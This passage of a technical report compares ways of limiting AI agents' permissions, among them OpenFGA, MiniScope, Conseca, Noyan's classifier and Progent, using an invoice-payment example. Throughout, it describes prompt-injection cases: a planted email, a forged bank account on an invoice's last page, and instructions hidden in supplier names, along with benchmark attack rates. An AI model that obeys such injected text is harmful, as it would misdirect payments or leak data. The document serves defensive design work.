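Recording a delegation typically took between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model may need to plan a payment. Memory use rose by at most 20%. However, average check times rose much more than the medians, so a minority of checks must have become considerably slower, mostly in the larger data sets. Delegation chains in the test extended at most two steps beyond the first agent, so it is hard to predict how the system would handle long ones. The experiment also did not measure how many attacks the overlay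 would stop, or how often it would block legitimate work.

### OpenFGA's separate checks for tasks and people

OpenFGA's own advice on agents, *Modeling Agents as Principals*, differs from the overlay. It lets an agent appear in the same rules as users. If a company makes a triage agent a member of a project, the agent can read all the project's issues but can't edit or delete them. These are lasting permissions, the set *A*, and they don't require a person to have delegated anything.

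OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* covers *T*. The task is itself a principal and starts with no permissions. When Maria asks for the payment, the company's software creates a task, links it to the invoice agent, and gives it permission to call the payment tool. A rule then requires that the task has the permission and that the agent making the call belongs to the task. If another agent tries to use the same task, OpenFGA denies the call. When the work ends, the software deletes the task's records, which removes the permission.

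The guide also shows how to limit the number of calls. A limit of one call to the payment tool would stop the agent from paying the invoice twice. But OpenFGA doesn't keep the count, so the application has to supply it with each request. If two payment requests arrive at the same moment and the application reports zero for each, OpenFGA would allow both.

OpenFGA differs from Ibrahim and Li mainly in how it handles *U*. Their overlay gives an agent access only through a person who has it. In OpenFGA's example of a project-management system, the rule for editing a project accepts an owner *or* a task with write permission, so a task can edit a project that the person behind it isn't allowed to edit. OpenFGA tells developers to handle this by making separate checks for the user and the task. This works as long as developers never forget the user check anywhere in the application. Ibrahim and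 Li's approach is safer because it builds that condition into the rule.

OpenFGA's approach is more flexible than that of Ibrahim and Li, who require agents to act only with a user's delegation. Under their rule, someone such as the finance director would have to delegate authority to the agent for the nightly payment run, and the run would stop when she left. With OpenFGA, the company could give the agent its own lasting permission.

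The guide also has patterns for "allow this for this session" and "always allow this", which are convenient for users tired of prompts. But if Maria chooses "always", the permission applies to all the agent's later tasks, and *T* becomes a standing permission again.

### When the agent needs more than the requester has

The intersection rule is based on the assumption that nobody should obtain through an agent what they couldn't obtain directly, but sometimes a company wants to allow this. Suppose a supplier has sent the same invoice to two subsidiaries. Before paying, the agent should check whether another subsidiary has already paid it. Maria can't see the other subsidiaries' books, so *U* excludes the check, and the rule makes a double payment more likely.

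One solution is to give the duplicate check to a separate service with its own access to all 20 sets of books. Maria's agent sends it an invoice number, and the service returns only yes or no. A "yes" would tell Maria that some other subsidiary deals with this supplier, which is slightly more than her role allows her to know, but most companies would probably accept that.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a more general solution, in which an agent has some permissions of its own and uses a different kind of token when it acts for someone else. The invoice agent could then run the duplicate check under its own identity and make the payment under Maria's authority. This addresses part of Hardy's complaint about the compiler, which couldn't indicate whose authority it was using for a given file. But the agent still chooses which token to present. If it looks up another subsidiary's invoices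 under its own identity and shows them to Maria, she sees data she shouldn't, even though both tokens are valid.

#### Azure SRE Agent

The reverse also happens, when an agent has less access than its task needs and has to borrow more. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud systems running, works this way. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that the agent has its own managed identity, and that the company chooses one of two levels for it. "Reader" is mainly for diagnosis, while "Privileged" lets the agent carry out approved changes itself. When a task requires an action, the agent proceeds as follows:

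1. It tries the action under its own identity.
2. If Azure refuses, the agent shows the person what failed and asks for permission to repeat the command with that person's credentials.
3. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can agree. An ordinary user of the agent can't.
4. The agent repeats the command under a token that represents the administrator.
5. After the task, it goes back to its own identity.

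The agent's permissions apply first, and then the administrator's apply for one task, rather than the intersection of the two. In the flow Microsoft describes, nothing in step 1 checks what the person asking may do in Azure. A junior employee who can talk to the agent might therefore learn things from it that Azure wouldn't show her directly, as Maria could with an agent that serves all the subsidiaries.

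It's still a sensible compromise for a company that chooses the Reader level, because the agent's standing permissions stay small and a named person has to lend it larger ones when it needs them. However, in what Microsoft calls deep investigations, the agent reuses the token for all operations within the task, though not in other tasks. If a finance manager lent the agent her permissions to pay Maria's 4,200-euro invoice, she might also enable further payments until the task ended.

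The Reader level also allows more than reading, because every agent automatically gets a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings throughout a subscription, Azure's unit for billing and administration. If a company finds the permissions on a group of resources too broad, it has to withdraw the whole group because it can't remove permissions individually.

### Several people behind one agent

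Ibrahim and Li's central guarantee is that each action can be traced to some person with the necessary permission, though not necessarily the person who asked. Suppose Maria and Jonas, a clerk at another subsidiary, have both delegated to the same invoice agent, which has live sessions in both subsidiaries. Maria asks about Jonas's invoices. The system finds a valid delegation chain from Jonas to the agent and a session in the right scope, so by the published formula it allows the request. Maria then sees figures she has no right to see, even though the proof is correct.

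The company could give each clerk a separate agent identity, which would restore the guarantee but require 200 identities. Or it could tie each request to one task and each task to one person. Auth0, which sells a relationship-based authorisation service, recommends the second approach. Its tasks record which agent is working, who started the task, which tools the agent may use and how long the task lasts. An agent acting for one user must not be able to use a task that another user created.

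This doesn't help if Maria and Jonas give the agent instructions together in one chat. Limiting the agent to what both may do, *U*<sub>Maria</sub> ∩ *U*<sub>Jonas</sub>, is safe, but here that includes no invoices. Allowing it everything that either may do would let each of them see the other's books. The agent could split the request into two tasks and send each answer privately, but then they would gain little from sharing a chat.

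Joint accounts break the rule in another way. Suppose two managers must approve any payment above 10,000 euros. Neither may make such a payment alone, so it is in neither manager's *U*, and combining the two sets in any way won't produce it. The permission belongs to the pair. Ibrahim and Li's group delegation is meant for such cases, but their rules have no general way to count approvals. Some other trusted component has to confirm that two of the three managers have agreed before the system records the delegation. If one of them changes her mind afterwards, somebody must remember to delete it. (A spending limit that several agents share also requires counting, in that case of money already spent.)

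### Withdrawing authority halfway through

Suppose the warehouse reports that the goods are damaged, and Maria cancels the payment after the invoice agent has already passed the work to the payment agent. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking any delegation also invalidate everything downstream of it, either through a central revocation service or messages to the systems involved. How quickly the revocation takes effect depends on where the authority is stored.

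With Ibrahim and Li's overlay, removing Maria's delegation breaks the chain, so the system refuses the payment agent's next request unless the agent also has a valid chain from Jonas and he too may pay this invoice. With OpenFGA, deleting the task's records stops both agents if they share one task. If the payment agent has its own narrower task, which is better for least privilege, the company's software must also find and delete that task's records.

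Signed tokens are harder to stop, because a program that accepts them may never check whether they've been revoked. Under the Transaction Tokens draft, a transaction token may outlive the access token exchanged for it, if the token service's policy permits. Its short lifetime limits the problem to a few minutes, but that may be long enough for an unwanted payment to go through.

If a cancellation doesn't arrive, an agent's access can still end by expiring. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website and an authorisation service in which the user chooses how much to trust each agent. A high-trust agent gets two hours from its first access, a medium-trust agent one hour, and a low-trust agent five minutes, after which it has to authenticate again. The user also sets which data each agent may see. The service issues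 each agent its key only once and refuses agents outside the group that the user named. Because the time limits depend on the agent and not on the task, they're a rather imprecise way to control payments, and an agent can do a lot even in five minutes.

Even immediate revocation can leave a task half done. If the payment agent has sent the 4,200 euros but hasn't yet marked the invoice as paid, cancelling its authority then leaves the invoice looking unpaid, and the next payment run could pay it again. So the company may want to withdraw *T* one action at a time, ending the agent's permission to make more payments but letting it finish recording this one.

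## Working out which permissions a task needs

When Maria types "Please pay the Hansen invoice", some component must turn her request into *T*, the task grant, before the agent begins. The agent may get stuck if *T* leaves out a permission it needs, while Maria's own limits and the agent's may not block a permission that *T* includes unnecessarily.

Researchers have tried matching the request's wording to scopes, choosing permissions that cover the agent's plan, having a language model write a policy, and training a classifier to predict the permissions. Whichever method a company uses, it has to write the result in a form the payment system can enforce, and OAuth already has one.

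### A format for the grant

The IETF's Rich Authorization Requests, also known as RFC 9396, adds a field called `authorization_details` to OAuth. It contains a list of objects that each describe one kind of access. Maria's grant might look like this:

```
[
  { "type": "invoice", "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "INV-20417" },
  { "type": "supplier_record", "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "hansen" },
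  { "type": "payment_initiation", "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "4200.00" },
    "creditorName": "Hansen",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" } }
]
```

Only the `type` field is compulsory. It determines which other fields an object may contain, and the login service must refuse any type or field it doesn't recognise. An object grants every combination of the values it lists, so one that listed "read" and "write" for both invoices and supplier records would let the agent change Hansen's bank details. Using separate objects for invoices and supplier records avoids this.

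The login service makes the approved details available to the payment system, which can then refuse a payment of 42,000 euros or a transfer to another account. But the details in this example don't limit the agent to one payment. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports that in an early trial, an agent working under a fixed task scope made a legitimate payment twice. Each API can define extra fields, so the company could add a maximum number of payments, though the payment system would have to keep count.

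The standard has no general method for determining whether one request covers less than another, because that depends on what the fields mean, which each API defines. A login service therefore needs rules for each type before it can check that an agent has passed on only part of its authority. Programs also have no standard way to find out which objects a system accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an individual draft from a bank employee, proposes that login services publish a description of each type.

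*Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises Rich Authorization Requests for lacking the concept of a task. Each call still needs its own permission, so in practice the user confirms every step. For Maria's invoice, the standard allows the login service to ask for approval of all three objects at once. But some component would need the contents of all three beforehand, including Hansen's account number, and the standard doesn't define how to work them out.

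### Matching the request to scopes

El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, let the agent ask for scopes but check its choice against the user's own words. Their design, developed at Cisco, would handle Maria's request as follows:

1. Maria sends her request through a proxy, a relay program that the login service trusts. The proxy records her words and passes them to the agent.
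2. The agent decides which tools it needs and asks for the matching scopes.
3. The proxy forwards this to the login service along with Maria's original request.
4. The login service compares each scope with her request and issues a token containing only those that match.

The agent can still ask for too much, but it can't misreport what Maria wanted.

Researchers tried two ways of checking whether a requested tool suits a task. In the first, a language model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task. The system converts this and the description of every available tool into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It approves the requested tool if that tool is the closest match and the similarity exceeds a threshold. In the second, a language model is given the task and one requested tool, and outputs whether the tool is suitable.

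To test them, the researchers took 12 public MCP servers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,056 tasks at each of three difficulty levels, which required one, two or three tools. They simulated requests for the right tools and for wrong ones. Most of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right ones, so they were plausible mistakes. The table also includes one result on tasks from Toucan, a public dataset. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong requests, an assumption that fits the published accuracy.

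| Method | Tools the task needs | Needed tools approved | Wrong tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | One | 55% | About 1% |
| Language model | One | 99% | About 7% |
| Language model | Two | 82% | About 10% |
| Language model | Three | 57% | About 13% |
| Language model, on Toucan | Three | 86% | About 21% |

Maria's payment needs three tools. If the model approves each needed tool with probability 0.57, and its mistakes are independent, it approves all three for only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of tasks and under-grants the other 81%. El Helou and colleagues report a similar under-grant rate, 78%, when they combine the decisions on each three-tool task.

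They attribute the better approval rate on Toucan to its wording. Toucan's tasks often list each action, whereas their own tasks only imply the actions. "Please pay the Hansen invoice" resembles the harder kind because it doesn't mention supplier records. Judging one tool at a time probably also makes such tasks harder, because reading a supplier record looks irrelevant to a payment unless one knows that the account number is stored there.

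GPT-4o both wrote the tasks and judged them, which may have inflated the results. But it is an old model, and a current one might do considerably better. A better model would still have to select from existing scopes, so even a perfect match for Maria's request would include the general scope for creating payments.

### Covering the agent's plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM Research, built *MiniScope*, which calculates the smallest set of permissions that would allow an agent's plan. It works from the plan and does not interpret the user's words.

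Beforehand, MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to find out which API methods (individual operations) each scope permits. If all the methods in scope *A* are also in scope *B*, it places *A* below *B* in a hierarchy. A scope's name is an unreliable guide to its breadth. In Outlook, for example, Mail.Read is not below Mail.ReadWrite, because it is documented as permitting at least one method that Mail.ReadWrite doesn't.

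When the agent submits a plan, a solver chooses scopes. Let *x*<sub>*v*</sub> be 1 if it chooses scope *v* and 0 if not, and let cost(*v*) be the number of methods that *v* permits. The solver minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>*v*</sub>

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan.

Suppose Maria's accounting system has separate scopes for reading invoices (5 methods), reading supplier records (4) and creating payments (3). It also has a combined scope for reading both kinds of record (12) and one for everything (40). The three separate scopes cover the plan and allow 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 methods. The combined reading scope plus the payment scope would allow 15, and full access would allow 40, so the solver selects the three separate scopes.

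If the combined scope permitted only eight methods, the solver would select it over the two separate reading scopes, which permit nine in total. A simpler rule that picked the narrowest scope for each call would not select the combined scope. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods have more than one scope that can authorise them.

At nine methods the two options would tie, and each might permit things the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best solution is unique. The cost model also counts methods without regard to what they do, so it would assign a lower cost to a scope that permitted only deleting invoices than to one for reading them. A company can replace the cost model with its own, and a company that pays suppliers would probably want to do so.

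#### How it compared with a language model

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, with requests written by a language model. They also gave other language models the same plans and scope lists and asked them to choose the scopes that granted the least privilege. Three proprietary models, including GPT 5, found MiniScope's solution in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT 5's scopes permitted 12% more methods than MiniScope's on average, and the scopes chosen by Qwen3-30B, an open model, permitted more than twice as many as MiniScope's.

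This comparison used MiniScope's own answers as the standard, so MiniScope made no mistakes by construction. The results are good evidence that a solver is better than a language model at a covering problem, but they don't show that the plans were sensible. The solver and the permission checks added 1–6% to the running time, whereas asking GPT 5 added about 50,000 tokens, or $0.063, to each request across several applications.

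The researchers also checked the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors request for outside services, and found that six connectors requested more than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only read access, but requested scopes that permitted 50 methods, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough. A company could use the solver to run this kind of audit without changing how its agents run.

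#### The smallest set for a bad plan

MiniScope has the weakness that Wei and Xiong identified, because its solver would also select exactly the permissions needed for a plan that exports the whole supplier list. MiniScope treats the plan as untrusted and relies on the user to notice an excessive request.

It also works at the level of scopes. Zhu and colleagues say it gives no guarantee when an attack makes the agent call the same tool with different arguments, such as another account number. They suggest also checking the planned arguments, which could limit a Slack message to its intended recipient. They left this as an optional extension because they feared that people asked to approve such details would stop reading them. That fear applies less to a payment, because Maria would want to check the amount and the recipient.

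### Writing a policy before the agent reads anything

Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), can restrict the arguments of an agent's actions. A language model writes a policy for each task, and ordinary code checks every action against it. To protect the policy from prompt injection, Conseca gives the model only the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and "trusted context", which is information that the developer has decided an attacker can't easily influence.

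In Google's example, a user named Alice asks the agent to read her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The trusted context contains users' names and email addresses, but not the text of any email. The resulting policy forbids deletion and allows the agent to send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. Each rule comes with a written reason, so an expert can check whether the rule matches it.

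For Maria, the trusted context could include the list of open invoices and the supplier register. The model could then write a rule allowing a payment only if it equals 4,200.00 euros and goes to Hansen's recorded account, which is a more detailed grant than scope matching can produce.

Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 office tasks and tested a prototype on them with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaging the results over five runs.

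| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to files or mail | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent thus completed two fewer tasks with Conseca than with no policy. The researchers explain that Conseca blocked steps the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and that their simple agent couldn't find another way. The evidence in the last column is thin because it comes from one planted email, which told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had in effect asked for it.

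Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two limits as fundamental. A policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. The model also sees only trusted context, so it can't predict actions that depend on anything else. If Maria says "do what Hansen's email asks", a model that can't read the email has no basis for writing a policy.

### Classifying the task

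The most detailed measurements come from *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, which Noyan published in September 2026. It tests a design from the earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, in which an agent gets a permission only if three sources agree:

- The role ceiling is a fixed list of what the department's agents may ever hold.
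- The classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- The prohibition layer removes a permission when it would form a dangerous combination with another, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites.

The data consist of 600 synthetic task prompts for an invented company with six departments. Each prompt has a label listing the minimum permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. An independent expert's labels agreed closely with these (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.967). Noyan used 500 prompts for training and kept 100 for testing.

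The main classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards. After about 14 minutes of training on one graphics processor, it gives each permission a confidence value. The system grants a permission if its value exceeds a threshold. Noyan sorts the permissions into three tiers of risk and sets higher thresholds for the riskier tiers. Permission to read a database, for example, requires a higher confidence value than a low-risk permission. The baseline is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model from Anthropic, which received the list of permissions and six worked examples but no training for this task.

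At the standard thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, RoBERTa withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and Haiku did so in 11%. RoBERTa granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of the tasks, and Haiku in 42%. Noyan prefers RoBERTa as a security gate because an attacker can use an unnecessary permission, while a missing one only interrupts the work.

That reasoning doesn't always hold. If the classifier withholds the purchase order, the agent might stop and report the problem, or it might pay without checking.

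#### Working out the exposure removed

Noyan's headline measure is the share of "attack surface" that a method eliminates. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its tier. There are four permissions in the riskiest tier, eight in the middle and three in the lowest, so an agent with all of them has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

If an agent receives permissions with a total weight of *g*, the method removes (31 − *g*) / 31 of the exposure. Suppose a finance task needs permissions with a total weight of 5. Of the rows below, only the finance department's role ceiling, which has a weight of 19, comes from Noyan's data. The others are invented.

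| What the agent receives | Weight granted | Unneeded weight | Needed weight withheld | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| The department's role ceiling | 19 | 14 | 0 | 38.7% |
| What it needs, plus permissions weighing 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 74.2% |
| Exactly what it needs | 5 | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |
| What it needs, minus a permission weighing 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 90.3% |
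| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The measure covers what an attacker could exploit after taking over the agent. An attacker can't use a permission the agent lacks, even one the task needs, so an agent that can't do the task at all gets the best score. Noyan therefore says one must read the measure together with the rate of under-grants.

In the experiment, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. The average weight granted fell from 31 to 22.35 with the ceiling, and to 4.85 with both. Adding the ceiling to the classifier gained only 0.2 points, all from two tasks in which the ceiling took away a permission the task required. These errors raised the share of tasks with an under-grant from 21% to 23%.

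Few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role ceiling is the more realistic baseline. The classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under that ceiling.

The prohibition layer did not affect the score, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination of permissions. The layer's rules allow exceptions for departments whose ordinary work needs such a combination. When Noyan removed those exceptions, exposure fell by another 0.6 points, but the share of tasks with an under-grant rose from 23% to 28%.

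### Choosing between over-grants and under-grants

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for systems that block access. Under-grants had to affect fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 permissions) had to be at least 0.90. The results below are for the classifiers on their own at the main settings.

| Classifier | Thresholds, from highest to lowest risk | Average unneeded weight | Tasks with an under-grant | Precision |
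|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 (recommended) | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 |
| Haiku | 0.8 for all | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| Haiku | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| Haiku | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

No setting met the standard. RoBERTa could reach the required precision but could not keep under-grants within the limit, and Haiku came close to meeting that limit only by granting much more than the tasks needed. The figures are also imprecise because there were 100 test tasks. RoBERTa's true under-grant rate at the recommended setting could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%.

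If these rates applied to the subsidiary's 12,000 invoices a year, RoBERTa would hold up about 2,520 of them, or ten each working day, and Haiku about 1,320. Someone would have to grant each missing permission, and a person who does this ten times a day may soon approve requests without much thought. Noyan recommends RoBERTa where the system only records what it would have blocked, and considers Haiku's extra risk acceptable where keeping work moving matters more.

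A company can improve both precision and the under-grant rate by replacing some predictions with fixed rules. Noyan replaced the classifier's decision on permission to send email outside the company with a list of allowed cases. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and under-grants fell from 21% to 18% of tasks. No other change in the study improved both. Noyan calls the change a proof of concept, and the result still missed the standard by eight percentage points.

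Noyan argues that the permissions themselves now cause more trouble than the classifier. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of all over-grants at the recommended setting. It covers both harmless and confidential tables, so a classifier can't grant access to one kind without the other. Noyan suggests splitting the permission by sensitivity. Maria's company has the same problem with "create payments". It would have to split that permission by supplier and amount before a correct prediction could protect much money.

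The under-grants had no such obvious remedy, because they were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions. It's also unclear how the system would work elsewhere, because the training and test prompts came from the same six departments and RoBERTa may have learned each department's habits instead of the company's policy. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and want studies to measure wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and delays as well as prevented attacks. Noyan reports wrongly refused requests, but Conseca's count of completed tasks is arguably more useful to a company, because an agent can sometimes work around a missing permission.

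### When the request leaves something open

If Hansen has three open invoices, a model may pick the most recent and usually be right, which isn't good enough for payments. With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent can leave the identifier blank in its request, and the login service fills it in after the user has chosen. In the IETF's example, a program asks to read a medical record without knowing its number, and the user selects the record. Maria could choose from the three invoices in the same way, and the company's software could then copy the amount and account number from its own records.

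For routine work, the company might not need a model. If Maria selects an invoice in the accounting system and clicks "pay with agent", ordinary software can fill in a template containing the three objects. The methods above are more useful for a general assistant that receives requests that have no template.

Some of the permissions a task needs become clear only after work has begun. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* says that an initial grant should leave room for useful discovery but limit the actions that can follow. For an invoice, the company could let the agent read the related purchase order and delivery note from the start. This gives the agent slightly more access than it needs whenever everything matches, but reading two related documents is a small risk compared with an unchecked payment.

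If the agent needs a permission that nobody foresaw, it has to ask again. In Zehavi's draft, a system that refuses a request can send back the exact `authorization_details` object it would accept, and the agent can submit that object to the login service. This is convenient, but the object describes what the system requires for the action, not what Maria's task requires. If the agent tried to pay the wrong supplier, it would still receive the object it needs to request permission for that payment.

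Permissions can also accumulate over a session. For each new step, MiniScope keeps all the permissions the user has already granted in that session and finds the smallest addition. Maria's assistant could therefore hold a broad set of permissions by the end of the afternoon, even though each addition was minimal.

Another option is to postpone part of the decision until the agent divides up the work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to choose tools and files for each assistant agent at that point. In its one illustrative case study, a main agent reviewing a disputed land boundary gives separate jobs to an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each of them much narrower access than the untrained one did, and the task still succeeded. However, the main agent may already have read hostile material by the time it divides up the work,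 and this could influence the permissions it hands out.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which concerns coding agents, limits this danger by setting a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent sees any project files or tool output. Agents that join later can receive authority only from within that ceiling. For Maria's invoice agent, the company could similarly fix the supplier, amount and account before the agent reads the invoice. The agent could then give other agents only authority it already had.

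### When someone else writes part of the request

Each of these methods relies on some text that an attacker might influence. For example, Maria may forward an email from Hansen with the words "please deal with this", and the email may say that the task also requires updating the supplier's bank details. A system that treats the whole message as her request will determine that the task needs permission to change supplier records.

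El Helou and colleagues' proxy records the full prompt, including anything Maria pasted into it. Conseca trusts direct user input for the same purpose. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". MiniScope trusts the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt, and would show Maria the extra permission before granting it. She could refuse if she recognised that paying a bill doesn't involve editing the supplier's record.

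Trusted context needs the same care. Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, and the Conseca paper notes that even an email address could in principle contain instructions. Employees maintain the supplier register in Maria's company, but suppliers choose their own names, so a name could contain instructions too. If the policy-writing model reads these names, the company should at least limit their length and format.

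*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes information that helps with a decision from authority to make it. Hansen's invoice may supply the amount, and the supplier register may supply evidence of which account is Hansen's, but neither may add a permission. A company could apply this by sending the classifier only what Maria typed herself and treating forwarded text as data. She would then have to write "pay the attached invoice" instead of "deal with this", because a classifier given only the vaguer request would probably grant too few permissions.

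If the classifier fails anyway, the role ceiling and the prohibitions remain. Noyan measured what the prohibitions would then add to the ceiling. They reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks would never have used the forbidden combination, but lost a permission because their department's ceiling contained both halves of it. For the finance department, where Maria would work, the prohibitions removed no permissions, so a poisoned request could still obtain any permission on its ceiling. All 600 prompts were legitimate requests, so the study doesn't measure how often an attacker could do this.

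## Checking each action while the task runs

Suppose the grant for Maria's invoice is exactly right at nine in the morning. The agent opens the invoice and finds a discount that it can confirm only in the purchase order, which its plan didn't include. The last page contains a request for customers to use a new bank account. At noon the company's fraud team puts Hansen's supplier record under review, but the agent has already queued the payment for the afternoon run. By three o'clock the grant lacks a permission the task needs and allows a payment the company no longer wants.

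Checking each action as it happens can catch such changes, provided that the check uses current information and the agent can't go around it.

### One request, two components

An enforcement point is the component that passes or blocks a request, and a decision point determines which it should do. Maria's company could put its enforcement point in a gateway in front of the payment system. A payment would then go like this:

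1. The agent calls the payment tool with an invoice number, an amount and a bank account.
2. The enforcement point holds the call, checks the agent's token and sends a description of the request to the decision point.
3. The decision point compares the request with the task grant, with Maria's and the agent's own permissions, and with company rules such as a ban on paying an invoice twice.
4. The decision point returns its answer, and the enforcement point either forwards the call or sends the agent a refusal.

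Steps 2 to 4 don't use the language model, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can change what the agent requests but not the rules that the decision point applies.

A company may buy the two components from different vendors. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common interface between them, developed by the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group. The foundation's members approved it as a final specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, as Jordan (2026) announced in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*. For Maria's payment, the enforcement point might send this:

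```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "maria",
                "properties": { "agent": "invoice-agent" } },
  "action":   { "name": "create_payment",
                "properties": { "amount": "4200.00", "currency": "EUR",
                                "account": "DE02100100109307118603" } },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "INV-20417" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-12-04T15:00+01:00" }
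}
```

Each request must include a subject, an action and a resource. The reply contains a true-or-false decision and sometimes a reason or a request for a stronger sign-in.

AuthZEN standardises the form of the question and the answer, but not the policy language or how a decision point keeps track of earlier events. Two products could therefore both follow the standard and give opposite answers about Hansen's payment. Many decision points also store no data of their own and rely on the enforcement point to send everything relevant, so a rule about bank accounts cannot work if the gateway leaves out the account. The information model has one subject and no separate field for an agent that acts for a user. The company therefore has to choose where to put the name of the second party, and both vendors' products have to read it from there.

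### Rules on tools and their arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a module between an agent and its tools that does both jobs. Its rules apply to a tool's name and to the arguments of each call. For Maria's invoice they might be, in simplified form:

```
allow read_invoice     when id == "INV-20417"
allow read_supplier    when id == "hansen"
allow create_payment   when invoice == "INV-20417"
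                       and amount == 4200.00
                       and account == "DE02100100109307118603"
```

Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. Ordinary code does the checking, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, much as in Conseca. Progent differs mainly in how it changes them later. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need updating, without seeing what the tool returned. If they may, a model reads the tool's output and proposes new rules. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, then compares the two sets. Let *A*(*P*) be the calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) the calls that the proposed rules would allow. If

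*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, which the company can assign to a person or to a fixed setting.

Suppose the rules at first allow a payment to any account in Hansen's record, and the agent then finds that the record contains only one. Limiting the payment to that account narrows the rules. Letting the agent read the purchase order would expand them, and so would letting it pay the account on the invoice's last page. The solver can establish that each of these expansions adds a permission, but not which is useful and which is fraudulent. Whoever approves expansions has to determine whether the task needs the added permission.

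Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the tools' output. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the rules.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
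| Updates on, a person reviews the initial rules and every expansion | 0% |

Approving every expansion worked better than never updating the rules, presumably because most updates narrowed the rules and only 6% expanded them. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

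GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks much better on their own. The attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) with no defence, and 0.5% of the time with Progent. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of a different gateway with two 2026 models, using 20 combinations of a banking task and an attack. No attack succeeded on either model, even without the gateway. With a strict list of allowed payees, the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. Progent's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many attacks it would prevent today, but they are better evidence that argument-level rules block the calls they exclude, whichever model makes them.

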